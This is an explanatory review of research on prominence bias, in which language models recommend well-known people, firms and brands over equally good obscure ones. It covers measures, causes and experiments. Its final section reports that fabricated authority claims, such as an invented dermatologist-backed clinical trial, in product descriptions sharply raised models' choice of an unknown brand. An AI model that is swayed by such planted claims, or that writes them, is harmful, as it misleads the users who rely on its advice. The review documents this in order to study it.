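# Prominence bias when language models recommend people, firms and institutions

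## What does it mean for a model to favor the well known?

Prominence bias is the tendency of an AI system to recommend a well-known person, firm or institution over a lesser-known one that would suit the request just as well. It now draws attention because people ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which doctor to see, where to eat and what to buy, and get a few names in reply. The language models behind these assistants learned from huge amounts of text, in which some names appear constantly and most hardly at all. Research on the bias grew out of older work on recommender systems, which pick films on a streaming service or products in an online shop.

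Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell, co-founders of the marketing companies SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, collected hundreds of differently worded requests for headphones. Most of the time the answers still included leaders like Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. The list is reasonable, since these are large companies and plenty of people like their headphones. But it leaves out a small maker with an equally good pair, which is worse for that maker than being ranked low.

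A patient shopper can still find a firm ranked ninth on a page of search results. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) points out that a results page shows ten options, even though attention drops steeply down the list, while an assistant's answer often names only three. Similarly, a traveler who asks an assistant where to work on a laptop in Canggu, Bali, gets three to eight venues from a market of thousands, with "no page two", as Pitenin (2026) puts it in *Invisible to the Machine*. Older work on fairness in search asked how to divide the good positions among candidates, but a three-name answer has no lower positions for the candidates left out.

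The names a model leaves out vary from one answer to the next, though. When Fishkin and O'Donnell had 600 volunteers repeat identical prompts, the odds of getting the same list twice were under 1 in 100, and the lists ran from two or three names to ten or more. Some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands nevertheless appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers. Any claim of bias therefore has to be about a firm's chance of appearing.

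Some terms are needed to state it. Prominence is how widely known or written about something is, which researchers measure by page views, review counts, citations or mentions in training text. Fit is how well an option meets the needs in the request, including its quality, price and suitability. A provider is whoever the assistant might recommend (the doctor, the café, the headphone maker), as distinct from the developer, the company that makes the model. For a given request and a given level of fit:

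prominence bias = P(appears in the answer | prominent) − P(appears in the answer | obscure)

A value of zero means that fame makes no difference among equally good options. A positive value means that fame by itself raises an option's chance of being recommended. The fault is worse if the obscure option fits better but is still less likely to be recommended. A model's habit of favoring its own developer's products is a different bias, because it depends on ownership rather than fame. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, put that bias at about 0.2 ranking positions.

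A list full of famous names does not establish any of this. In a hypothetical case, three towns each have 24 clinics that would suit a patient equally well, and an assistant names three clinics per answer, all of them suitable.

| Town | Suitable clinics, famous | Suitable clinics, obscure | Famous share of the names given | Chance for each famous clinic | Chance for each obscure clinic | Prominence bias |
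|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 12.5 points |
| C | 4 | 20 | 50% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 30 points |

Three of every four names in the answers for towns A and B are famous, but only town B's answers are biased, because most of the good clinics in town A are famous. Town C's answers look the most balanced but have by far the largest bias. Telling the towns apart requires knowing how many good obscure clinics exist, which is usually unknown.

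### Are the famous better anyway?

Well-known options are often better, up to a point. In *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) sorted the items in several collections of user ratings, from Amazon products to films on the Chinese site Douban, into 30 groups by popularity. In many collections, the more popular groups had higher average ratings, but in a considerable portion the correlation was weak or even negative. They also followed single items over time and found that a large proportion had lower ratings during bursts of clicks. They interpret popularity as a mix of quality and conformity, where people click on what others are clicking on and then like it less.

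Their method for pulling the two apart is worth a look because it shows what such a separation has to assume. The predicted appeal of an item to a user is

tanh(q + c) × softplus(m)

where q is a fixed quality score for the item, c is a bandwagon effect that adds up past clicks and gives recent ones more weight, and m is the match between the user's taste and the item. (The two functions only keep the numbers in a workable range.) The model learns all three from past behavior. When it comes to recommending, Zhao and colleagues set c to zero, so that an item keeps the part of its popularity that quality earned and loses the rest. This works only if quality stands still while fashion moves. That is reasonable for a film. A restaurant can lose its chef.

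Researchers who study assistants mostly look for separate measures of visibility and quality instead. For restaurants, Ibrahim and Zaki measure visibility by the number of Google Maps reviews and quality by the star rating. For doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers, they use official registries. They acknowledge that star ratings cluster near the top of the scale, rise with visibility and can be manipulated. If famous restaurants' ratings are too high, some real bias will be mistaken for good judgment. Any error in the measure of fit carries over into the estimate of prominence bias.

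### Popularity bias before language models

This problem appeared first in recommender systems, where it is called popularity bias. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each user what people with similar histories have chosen. The method relies on data such as clicks, purchases and ratings. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) explains that popular items have more of this data almost by definition. In the paper's own test, a language model was less prone to the bias than the older methods.

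The "frequently bought together" box in an online shop shows how favoring popular items reinforces itself. The shop's software looks for pairs of products that often appear in the same baskets. Two bestsellers easily meet that condition, while two niche products that go well together may have sold jointly only a few times. So the box fills with bestsellers, more shoppers see and buy them, and the next round of training data contains even more of those purchases. Ratings add to the effect, because people tend to rate things they like and popular items are often decent.

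Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers on the subject. The oldest, by Park and Tuzhilin in 2008, did not use the term "popularity bias" but dealt with how to recommend from the "long tail", the many little-known items in a catalogue. A year later, Fleder and Hosanagar studied how recommenders can concentrate sales on blockbusters. Interest rose sharply around 2018, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest was mostly because of a wider concern with fairness. They criticize most of the papers for assuming that recommending popular items is bad in itself, and nearly all of them for testing remedies on stored data and hardly ever on people.

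Yet a bestseller list is not obviously wrong, and popular items are a sensible first recommendation for a new user about whom the system has no information. Klimashevskaia and colleagues therefore count a focus on popular items as bias only where it limits the value of the system or harms someone involved. Lichtenberg and colleagues similarly accept that a system recommends popular items more often if those items are more relevant to the user. They liken this to equality of opportunity, as opposed to a rule that requires equal rates for everyone. The definition of prominence bias above follows the same principle, so town A does not show the bias.

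The measured bias depends on the definition. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, found that "popularity bias" refers to three separate ideas: how popular the recommended items are on average, how far recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how much more popular a user's recommendations are than that user's past choices. If someone watches only blockbusters and is recommended only blockbusters, the first measure is high and the third is zero. The third measure, "popularity lift", is 500/1,000, or 0.5, for a user whose past choices averaged 1,000 plays and whose recommendations average 1,500. An assistant answering a stranger has no history to compare its recommendations with, so the standard has to come from the request itself.

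Field evidence is mixed on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. In a large test on a North American retailer's site, which the survey describes, a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so overall sales became less diverse. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes a Netflix experiment in which updates to the recommender made viewing less concentrated on the most popular titles. For 60 days in 2025, one group among 8.5 million subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender while another received every update. The updates shifted recommendations and viewing toward moderately popular titles, with minimal effect on the most niche, and people watched more overall.

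Aridor and colleagues at Netflix explain this with a simple model. Each viewer has one best title, which the system identifies with some probability. That probability is lower for titles with little data, and when the system fails, it shows a superstar title instead. Viewers whose best title is the superstar still get what they want, so the failures only affect people who prefer something less popular. On this account, popularity bias is largely due to a shortage of information. Better methods reduce it if there is enough data to work with, but they do little for the most obscure titles.

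### How researchers test a language model

Two design choices determine what a test can find. The first is whether the prompt supplies the candidates. In a closed-list test, the researcher supplies them and can make the offers identical except for their names, so any preference for the famous name must come from the name itself. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) did this with ten skincare products, each with a fair share of 10%. This design gives the cleanest causal evidence available, but most users never supply a list of candidates when they ask for, say, a café in Canggu.

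When a request is open-ended, the model has to come up with the candidates itself, and it may leave out an obscure provider before comparing any. Pitenin argues that the two designs measure different steps of one process, entry into the answer and choice among those already in it, so their results can differ on what matters without either being wrong. I accept this only as far as the measurements allow, because open-ended audits observe real providers, which differ in many ways besides fame.

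 Famous cafés also tend to be older, larger and better placed, and an audit can adjust only for the differences it has recorded.

An open-ended audit also needs a baseline for judging omissions. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, compares each answer with the listings that the particular user could take and checks whether a better one was available. This shows whether an omission left the user with a worse option, which a count of missing names cannot show.

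The other choice is whether the model can search the web. A model with search retrieves current pages before it answers, while one without it relies only on what it learned in training. Ibrahim and Zaki put the same 2,010 prompts to one model both ways. The share of recommended doctors who matched a real clinician in the right city was 10.8% without search and 63.9% with it. A finding about a model therefore applies to the configuration tested, and users often can't tell which configuration produced an answer. The run without search cost $20 in fees and the run with search cost $163, which gives researchers on small budgets a reason to leave search off.

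### The measures

The invisibility rate is the share of real providers in a market that no answer in an audit recommends. If a town has 50 dentists and an assistant only recommends 10 of them, the rate is 80%. Of 4,776 venues in Bali, Pitenin found 4,087 that four assistants never recommended in 2,208 answers, a rate of 85.6%. Norly, which funded and ran the study, discloses a commercial interest in the subject. Some invisibility is unavoidable when answers are short, but if the 9,791 recommendations in those answers had been spread randomly across the venues, only about 13% of venues would have received none. Good advice wouldn't be random either, since many of the venues will have suited none of the requests, so the gap shows that the assistants were highly selective but not what they selected for.

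The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares, and it rises as fewer providers hold more of the market. If four firms have 25% each, the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.52. The HHI can be low even when invisibility is high. If 100 firms out of 1,000 split all the recommendations evenly, the HHI is 0.01, but the other 90% of firms are invisible.

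Jaccard overlap is the number of names two lists share, divided by the number of distinct names across the two. Lists of A, B, C and B, C, D share two names out of four, for an overlap of 0.5. Two top-20 lists with ten names in common have an overlap of only 0.33, because they contain 30 distinct names.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an assistant recommends 20 of 100 restaurants that have a website and 10 of 100 that have none, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association. For a graded quantity such as review count, Pitenin gives the ratio for an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly a venue's typical distance from the average. None of these ratios shows cause by itself, because restaurants with websites, for example,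 may also be better run.

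## Why would a language model favor the well known?

An assistant asked to recommend headphones may name Sony and Bose simply because those names are so common in its training text that they come up first. The model may also treat fame as a sign of quality, which it sometimes is. If the assistant searches the web, it may find mostly pages about big brands. The last stages of training, in which people or other models grade answers, may also reward safe and familiar ones. Anyone who wants to change the result needs to know which of these causes apply, because a search tool can help a model that has never encountered a small maker but does little for a model that knows of the maker and still doesn't recommend it.

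### Frequent names are easier to recall

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each according to probabilities it learned in training. When it answers an open-ended request from memory, a firm can appear only if its name is fairly probable where the list begins. A brand that appeared a million times in training text about good headphones has a large advantage over one that appeared a dozen times, even if no sentence compared the two.

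Checking this requires counting names in the training text, which most developers don't publish. The developer of OLMo, a family of open models, publishes all of it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed that text, 7.4 trillion tokens, and counted mentions of people, places, organizations, artworks and products drawn at random from the database Wikidata. They kept the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names of each type, 2,000 in all. Then they showed pairs of names to two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), asked which was more popular, and turned the answers into a ranking. They measured real-world popularity by Wikipedia page views up to the end of 2024, when the training text ends.

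The table shows how closely each ranking matches the ranking by mentions, averaged over the five types. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation with mentions in the training text | All names | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Judgments of the 7-billion model | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
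| Judgments of the 32-billion model | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments of popularity match the training text more closely than they match popularity in the world. That is plausible, but they report only correlations with mentions. The comparison also requires the correlation between the models' judgments and page views, which is missing. The correlations for the full set are high partly because it was chosen to include extremes, and any measure that can tell a very common name from a very rare one will do well on it. Among the rare names, where most small providers would fall, the correlation is weak.

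Judging popularity is also different from making a recommendation. A model that ranks Hilton above a family guesthouse is right if the question is which is more popular. The study shows only that models can judge fame fairly accurately, and this knowledge could then bias their recommendations.

Errors in recommendation tasks fit the idea that rare names are harder to recall. In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), items of below-average popularity made up 15.4% of correct recommendations but 40.0% of wrong ones. A second comparison in the same paper had a much smaller gap, 38.6% against 44.5%. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts from training text to a model's answers, found that how often a fact appeared did not fully explain whether the model learned it. Among facts that appeared over a thousand times, those the model got right came somewhat more often from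 passages that spelled out both names involved. Indirect mentions of a firm may therefore do less to help a model learn about it.

### Fame as a shortcut

Models can favor the better-known of two names even when both are in the prompt, and difficulty of recall can't explain that preference. Suppose a model is asked whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text of OLMo-2, an earlier OLMo generation, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and tested them on such questions throughout training. At first the models picked the name they had seen more often. Later they picked by position, always the first name or always the last. They started to pick the larger country only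 after that, and only if the training data included enough worked comparisons.

Chan and colleagues then selected the training text again so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and the models learned the real task sooner. This is an experiment on the training data itself, so it is the best evidence that uneven mentions cause the preference, at least in models of 163 million parameters. (Evening out the mentions also changed what the text was about, which may account for some of the effect.)

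The same stages appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on ordinary text. In its earliest saved version, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 variants of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower of two values, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. So at that stage the model was giving the name it had seen more often, not inferring that famous countries are big. That habit mostly fades, but late in training the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

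Finished models also contradict their own figures. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models to make comparisons such as rivers by length, cities by population and universities by enrollment. They also asked for each number separately. Comparing those numbers would have given clearly better results than the models' direct answers. A model could give roughly correct lengths for the Danube and the Nile and still name the wrong river as longer.

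To find out why the models' answers didn't always match the numbers, Lehmann and colleagues built a set of pairs in which the more popular entity was the larger one half the time. They similarly balanced the order of the names, the words usually found near them, and whether the model's own numbers were right. Popularity had a small effect in models of every size. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger entity was also the more popular one. At a ratio of 1.2, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time when the smaller entity is more popular is right 72% of the time when the larger one is. The order of the names had a larger effect, with a ratio of almost 2 in one small model.

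Larger models did better, but more accurate numbers don't explain why, since some mid-sized models had more accurate figures than models several times their size. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to use their numbers when the numbers were reliable, which the smallest models did not. Letting models reason in writing before they answered raised accuracy by another 5 to 9 points. This suggests that models use the shortcut partly as a fallback when they have little else to go on, so they are likely to use it for a request like "a good accountant in Leeds", where they usually have very little information.

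### A test with deliberately famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and a partly overlapping group at Innsbruck tested the same idea on factual questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), they took 12,210 questions with known answers, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and scored every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They used these answers to build six multiple-choice versions of each question, which they gave to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

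| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | Three in steps of popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
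| None of the above | The most popular one and the two least popular, with "none of the above" as the right answer | 14.5% |

The headline result, a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the option chosen, comes from one model on one set of questions, the popular trap. The average for all 22 models on that set was −0.86. Much of this correlation comes from the design of the questions. Every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the right one, so any mistake counts as a popular choice, and a model that guessed blindly would also get a strongly negative correlation. The same objection applies to the finding that, on questions models could answer without any options, 99.8% of errors went to a more popular name.

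Accuracy is a better guide, and on average it barely changed: 43.8% with famous wrong answers and 43.3% with obscure ones. About 29% of the errors with famous wrong answers were on questions the same model got right with obscure ones, which Abdallah and colleagues take as proof that fame, not ignorance, caused those errors. But since the averages are nearly equal, about as many answers must have flipped the other way. A real effect might still be hidden, for two reasons. Very famous wrong answers can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Also, when a question had too few obscure candidates, the baseline options took their place, which reduces the contrast between the two versions.

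Stronger models did score clearly lower in the trap version than in the reverse version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, fell from 67.3% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. In the "none of the above" version, where all three names are wrong, models chose the famous name 34% of the time, the two obscure names about 28% each, and "none of the above" 11% of the time. Fame had a small effect compared with the models' tendency to pick a name when none was right, which is worrying if people rely on them for advice.

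The mechanism that Abdallah and colleagues propose is misplaced confidence. On one set of trap questions, the models gave their chosen option a probability of about 52% whether it was obscure or famous, yet the obscure choices were right 46% of the time and the famous ones about 3%. Their remedy, called PopDebias, treats a model's probability for an option as partly a bonus for fame and tries to take the bonus out:

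adjusted probability ∝ p × (1 − b × popularity ÷ highest popularity among the options)

Here p is the model's original probability and b is the strength of the bias, as estimated by a small statistical model trained on a tenth of the questions. In the paper's example, a famous wrong answer starts at 40% and the right answer, which is much less famous, starts at 20%. With b at about 0.73, the famous option keeps 27% of its score and the right one keeps 72%, so the right answer ends up with the higher score. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence.

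PopDebias raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. I would not read much into that gain, since always picking the least famous option would score 100% there. Two other results are more useful. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.6% with random wrong answers, and it didn't fall in the reverse version, where it went from 43.3% to 45.8%. Simply warning the models not to go by popularity raised accuracy by under three points in three models and lowered it by four in another. PopDebias needs a probability and a popularity score for each option, and most commercial assistants don't provide the probabilities.

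### When fame is good evidence

Favoring the well known is a shortcut that exists because it often works. In the OLMo-2 training text, how often a country is mentioned correlates with its area at 0.62, so a model with no other information should guess that the more famous country is larger. Popular products are also often better rated. A careful adviser would likewise hesitate to recommend a firm with four glowing reviews over one with a thousand good ones, and how much hesitation is reasonable can be calculated.

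Suppose that firms in some trade have true ratings averaging 4.0 with a variance of 0.25, and that single reviews scatter around a firm's true rating with a variance of 1. The best estimate for a firm with n reviews then lies between the trade's average and the firm's own:

estimate = 4.0 + n/(n + 4) × (firm's average − 4.0)

The 4 in the denominator is the review variance divided by the variance among firms, 1 ÷ 0.25. An established firm with an average of 4.4 over 1,000 reviews gets an estimate of about 4.40, almost exactly its own average. The results for a newcomer with an average of 4.7 are as follows.

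| Newcomer's reviews | Weight on its own average | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 4.35 |
| 6 | 60% | 4.42 |
| 8 | 67% | 4.47 |
| 20 | 83% | 4.58 |
| 100 | 96% | 4.67 |

The newcomer loses with four reviews, so preferring the established firm is good judgment at that point, but the newcomer wins with six. Someone who dislikes risk might lower each firm's score to account for the remaining uncertainty, say by one standard deviation, which is 1/√(n + 4) here. The newcomer still takes the lead at 19 reviews. The effect of reasonable caution shrinks quickly as reviews accumulate, so a preference for the famous firm over a newcomer with 100 reviews and a better average needs another explanation.

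One such explanation is that the evidence never reached the model. An assistant answering from memory may have been trained on the famous firm's reviews and none of the newcomer's, much like the Netflix recommender that shows a superstar title for lack of data. Choosing the famous firm is still cautious given the data the model has, but the newcomer loses out despite its 100 reviews.

There is limited evidence that recommendations do not follow quality at all. *Who Gets Named* (2026) cites a study of twelve brands that found almost no correlation (0.056) between the quality of a brand's reputation and how often models recommended it. With so few brands, a correlation must reach nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

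### What search brings back

More people write about famous firms and link to them, so search results could lead a model to recommend those firms even if the model itself had no bias toward them. *Who Gets Named* cites a second study, which covered 128 brands in twelve markets and found that 85.7% of the web addresses models cited about a brand led to sites the brand did not control. A small firm with an excellent website may therefore be missing from most of the pages that models cite. The figure doesn't compare famous brands with obscure ones, though, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

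Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, put 250 buying questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without search, and to Perplexity's sonar-pro, which always searches. The two systems without search agreed with each other on the leading brand more often than either agreed with Perplexity. One would expect this if search changes which brand leads, but the systems also differ in other ways, and the agreement rates don't show whether search favored bigger or smaller names. Żatuchin, who works at the AI-visibility company Rankfor.AI, says the study does not measure any of the causes it discusses.

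Search may just as well reduce prominence bias, because it supplies names the model could not have recalled. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, far more of the recommended doctors were real when search was on, which suggests this. But models sometimes don't use search even when they have it. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it to recommend a brand in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, and it never searched.

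### Training on approval

After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on comparisons between answers, so that it learns to write the kind graders prefer. If graders prefer what is familiar, this training could push the model toward the best-known names. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in human ratings. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a model without the further training gave it. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful. That may be a bias toward the familiar, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but typical answers may also just be easier to read.

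They also worked out what this does to a model. If graders add a bonus of α for typicality, and β is the strength of the rule that keeps the trained model close to the original, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

(original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any bonus makes γ larger than 1, which widens existing gaps. If the original model would name two equally good restaurants 60% and 40% of the time, the split becomes 69% to 31% with γ at 2, and 88% to 12% with γ at 5. Typicality works as a tiebreaker, much as the brand name did among the identical skincare offers in Chu and Hou's experiment. But the ratings in *Verbalized Sampling* were of whole texts, and there seems to be no direct test of whether human graders prefer answers that recommend famous providers. Żatuchin points out that graders also like complete and even-handed answers,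 which would counter this effect by rewarding a model for naming more options.

Parikh's study comes closest to testing the simple explanation, and its results go against it. Most of the 102 models in the study answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories, usually moving from the market leader to a brand with a specialist following, such as from Chrome to Firefox or from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Parikh could follow the change through training for three open models. Training on example answers mostly did not change the pick between the two brands, but later training on comparisons between better and worse answers shifted it toward the specialist brand by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points.

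The comparison data contained almost no brands, so the models can't have copied these picks from it. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the judges, which in these cases were mostly other models. Studies of model judges don't settle this. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, but it finds that further training makes a model's writing more predictable while barely changing what the model prefers as a judge.

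The two lines of evidence may be compatible, because the most typical name depends on the sentence. Before the further training, one of Parikh's models named Chrome in 10 of 20 tries when completing a sentence about a well-known browser, and Firefox in 13 of 20 when completing a sentence recommending a good browser. If advice in the training text often names Firefox, a bonus for typical advice would favor Firefox too. Most measures of prominence count every mention of a name, so they would miss this.

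None of this helps a truly obscure provider much. Brooks and Singapore Airlines are famous companies, and the models that passed over the market leader agreed on the same alternative. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found this pattern well beyond brands. When 105 models each had to give one example from an everyday category, such as a tree, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies in 28 of 96 categories, and the models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same runner-up.

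## Does a famous name win when the offers are identical?

Chu and Hou asked language models to choose between one well-known skincare brand and nine invented ones. They picked skincare because buyers can't easily judge a cream before using it and often go by the name. In each trial, a model saw ten products of one type, such as moisturizers, and had to recommend one to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. The real brand was CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD. GPT-4o-mini made up the other names, such as HydraSync Therapy, and Chu and Hou dropped any that had more than 100 Google results or that a model seemed to know. All ten products had the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000). Only the names and the short, neutral descriptions differed.

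GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand over invented ones in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese, although its fair share was 10%. If invented names are a good proxy for obscure firms, this is a prominence bias of 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

### How much better must the unknown brand be?

The preference mostly disappears once the unknown brand is clearly better. In a second experiment, the models chose between one real and one invented brand, each with either good or poor specifications. The real brand won about 97% of the time when both had good specifications or both had poor ones, but 3% of the time when only the invented brand had good ones.

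Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand one small advantage at a time. With no advantage, it won 4% to 6% of the choices. An extra 0.1 stars raised that to 64%, a price 10% lower to 67%, and twice as many reviews to 80%. Larger advantages added little. The paper's break-even points are 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount and 1.6 times the reviews, which is where a straight line between the results with no advantage and with the smallest advantage crosses 50%. Nobody tested advantages that small, so the true break-even on ratings could be anywhere between zero and 0.1 stars.

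The models behind this average also differ widely. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with the largest rating advantage tested, it never won more than 42.5% of the time with Claude. No rating advantage in the tested range was enough to break even with Claude, so a newcomer would have to compete on something other than ratings.

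Some of this may reflect insensitivity to small rating differences rather than brand. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested models in a simulated online shop called ACES. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier version, chose one of the other seven in 28.7% of trials, although no famous name could have influenced the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose a lower-rated listing.

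### Why brand explains 1.2% and still decides ties

In a fourth experiment, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products and varied the specifications, the order of the list and the brand. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position in the list 6.5%, and brand 1.2%. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, show how such a small brand effect is consistent with 670 wins out of 670.

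| Specifications | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A product with high specifications ranked first and one with low specifications ranked close to last, whatever its name. The name mattered only for products with middling specifications, where it made a difference of about four places.

A factor's share of variance depends on how much the experimenters vary each factor. Here the specifications ranged from poor to excellent, so they account for most of the spread in ranks. In the first experiment the specifications were identical, so brand accounted for all of the spread. The 1.2% is also low because only about one product in ten was a real brand. If half the products had been real brands, the same average ranks would have made it roughly 3%.

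So how much a famous name matters in practice depends on how often real offers are nearly tied. They often are, at least on paper, because rival products tend to have similar ratings and prices.

### Do models prefer fame, or just avoid unknown names?

Chu and Hou got the same result when they repeated the skincare test with USB-C cables, where the real brand was Anker, and AA batteries, where it was Duracell. Buyers can compare these products more objectively than skincare, but the real brand still won all 213 valid trials. When the invented brand was rated 0.1 stars higher, it won 43% of the time against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

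A more serious objection is that every rival had an invented name, so the models may have avoided names they had never seen, which is sensible if an unknown brand might be a scam. Chu and Hou reply that a model that strongly distrusted unknown names would choose one only if it had a large advantage, and that a general distrust would not make Anker harder to beat than Duracell. The first point rules out strong distrust but not mild distrust, which would be enough to decide a tie. The second is weak too, because the invented cable and battery brands had different names, and some may have sounded more trustworthy than others.

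Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested the objection directly. They took 24 questions from Italian shoppers' searches in sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. For each question, they gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, five product pages to rank. Four of the pages stayed the same throughout. On the fifth, they changed only the names, using the true brand, a better-known real brand, a less-known real brand or an invented one. The better-known brand had at least four times as many Google searches as the less-known one.

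The page ranked 3.21 on average with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones. About a third of that 0.44-place drop came from changing the product name, and the rest from changing the brand. With the same invented product name, even the less-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented brand. But the better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above the less-known one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

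The advantage in the skincare result therefore seems to come mainly from the model recognizing a name at all, and much less from how famous the name is. This is somewhat reassuring for mid-sized brands that models already know, but not for new or very small firms, whose names a model may recognize no better than invented ones. Even the "less-known" brands in the experiment were familiar enough that models had already mentioned them when asked the same questions.

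The effect is also far smaller than in the skincare test, as expected if names mostly break ties. Monaco and colleagues used real pages with different content, so the models could also choose based on that content. Their test is imperfect too, because the models may sometimes have recognized the original brand under another name. When asked to guess the brand from the text with the names removed, they were right 38% of the time. But Monaco and colleagues found no link between how often models guessed correctly and how much the true name helped.

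### Wording that looks like evidence

If a small advantage is enough to break a tie, a false claim of one might be too. Chu and Hou tested this by keeping all specifications identical and adding a persuasive line to the invented brand's description. The most effective kind of line appealed to authority, falsely saying that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants had confirmed that it worked. This raised the invented brand's share of head-to-head wins from about 4% to 73%. Lines about the product's popularity with other buyers raised it to 51%. Lines about limited stock, comparisons with more expensive products and warnings about skin damage raised it to only 10% to 13%.

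Chu and Hou converted the 73.3% share of wins into stars by finding the rating advantage that had produced the same share in the earlier experiment. Options rated 0.1 stars higher had won 64.3% of choices and those rated 0.2 stars higher had won 76.7%, so 73.3% corresponds to about 0.17 stars. By the same method, it is equivalent to a 15.3% discount or 1.9 times the reviews.

The estimate of 0.17 stars is less precise than it looks. The confidence interval for the authority line's win rate runs from 59% to 87%. The low end is equivalent to a rating advantage of about 0.09 stars, but the high end has no equivalent because no rating advantage in the experiment won more than 77% of the time. Claude's result can't be converted to stars at all, because the authority line won 55% of the time, more than any rating advantage did.

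Models also reacted differently to stronger claims. The aggressive version of the authority line mentioned a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and approval from 97% of dermatologists. It raised the invented brand's wins from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini but cut them from 55% to 9% with Claude. Adding a popularity claim to the moderate version also lowered the brand's wins with Claude (to 21%) and raised them with GPT-4o-mini (to 91%). Chu and Hou suggest that Claude treats the combination as too good to be true. They tested only three strengths of each claim, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

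The content of the line seems to matter, not the polish. Monaco and colleagues had a model rewrite their product pages in three ways, one of them more authoritative, while keeping every fact the same. The rewrites gained 0.02 places on average, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.05. Chu and Hou's line added a claim about a clinical trial, which would be a good reason to prefer the product if the trial had taken place, but the models had no way to check whether it had.

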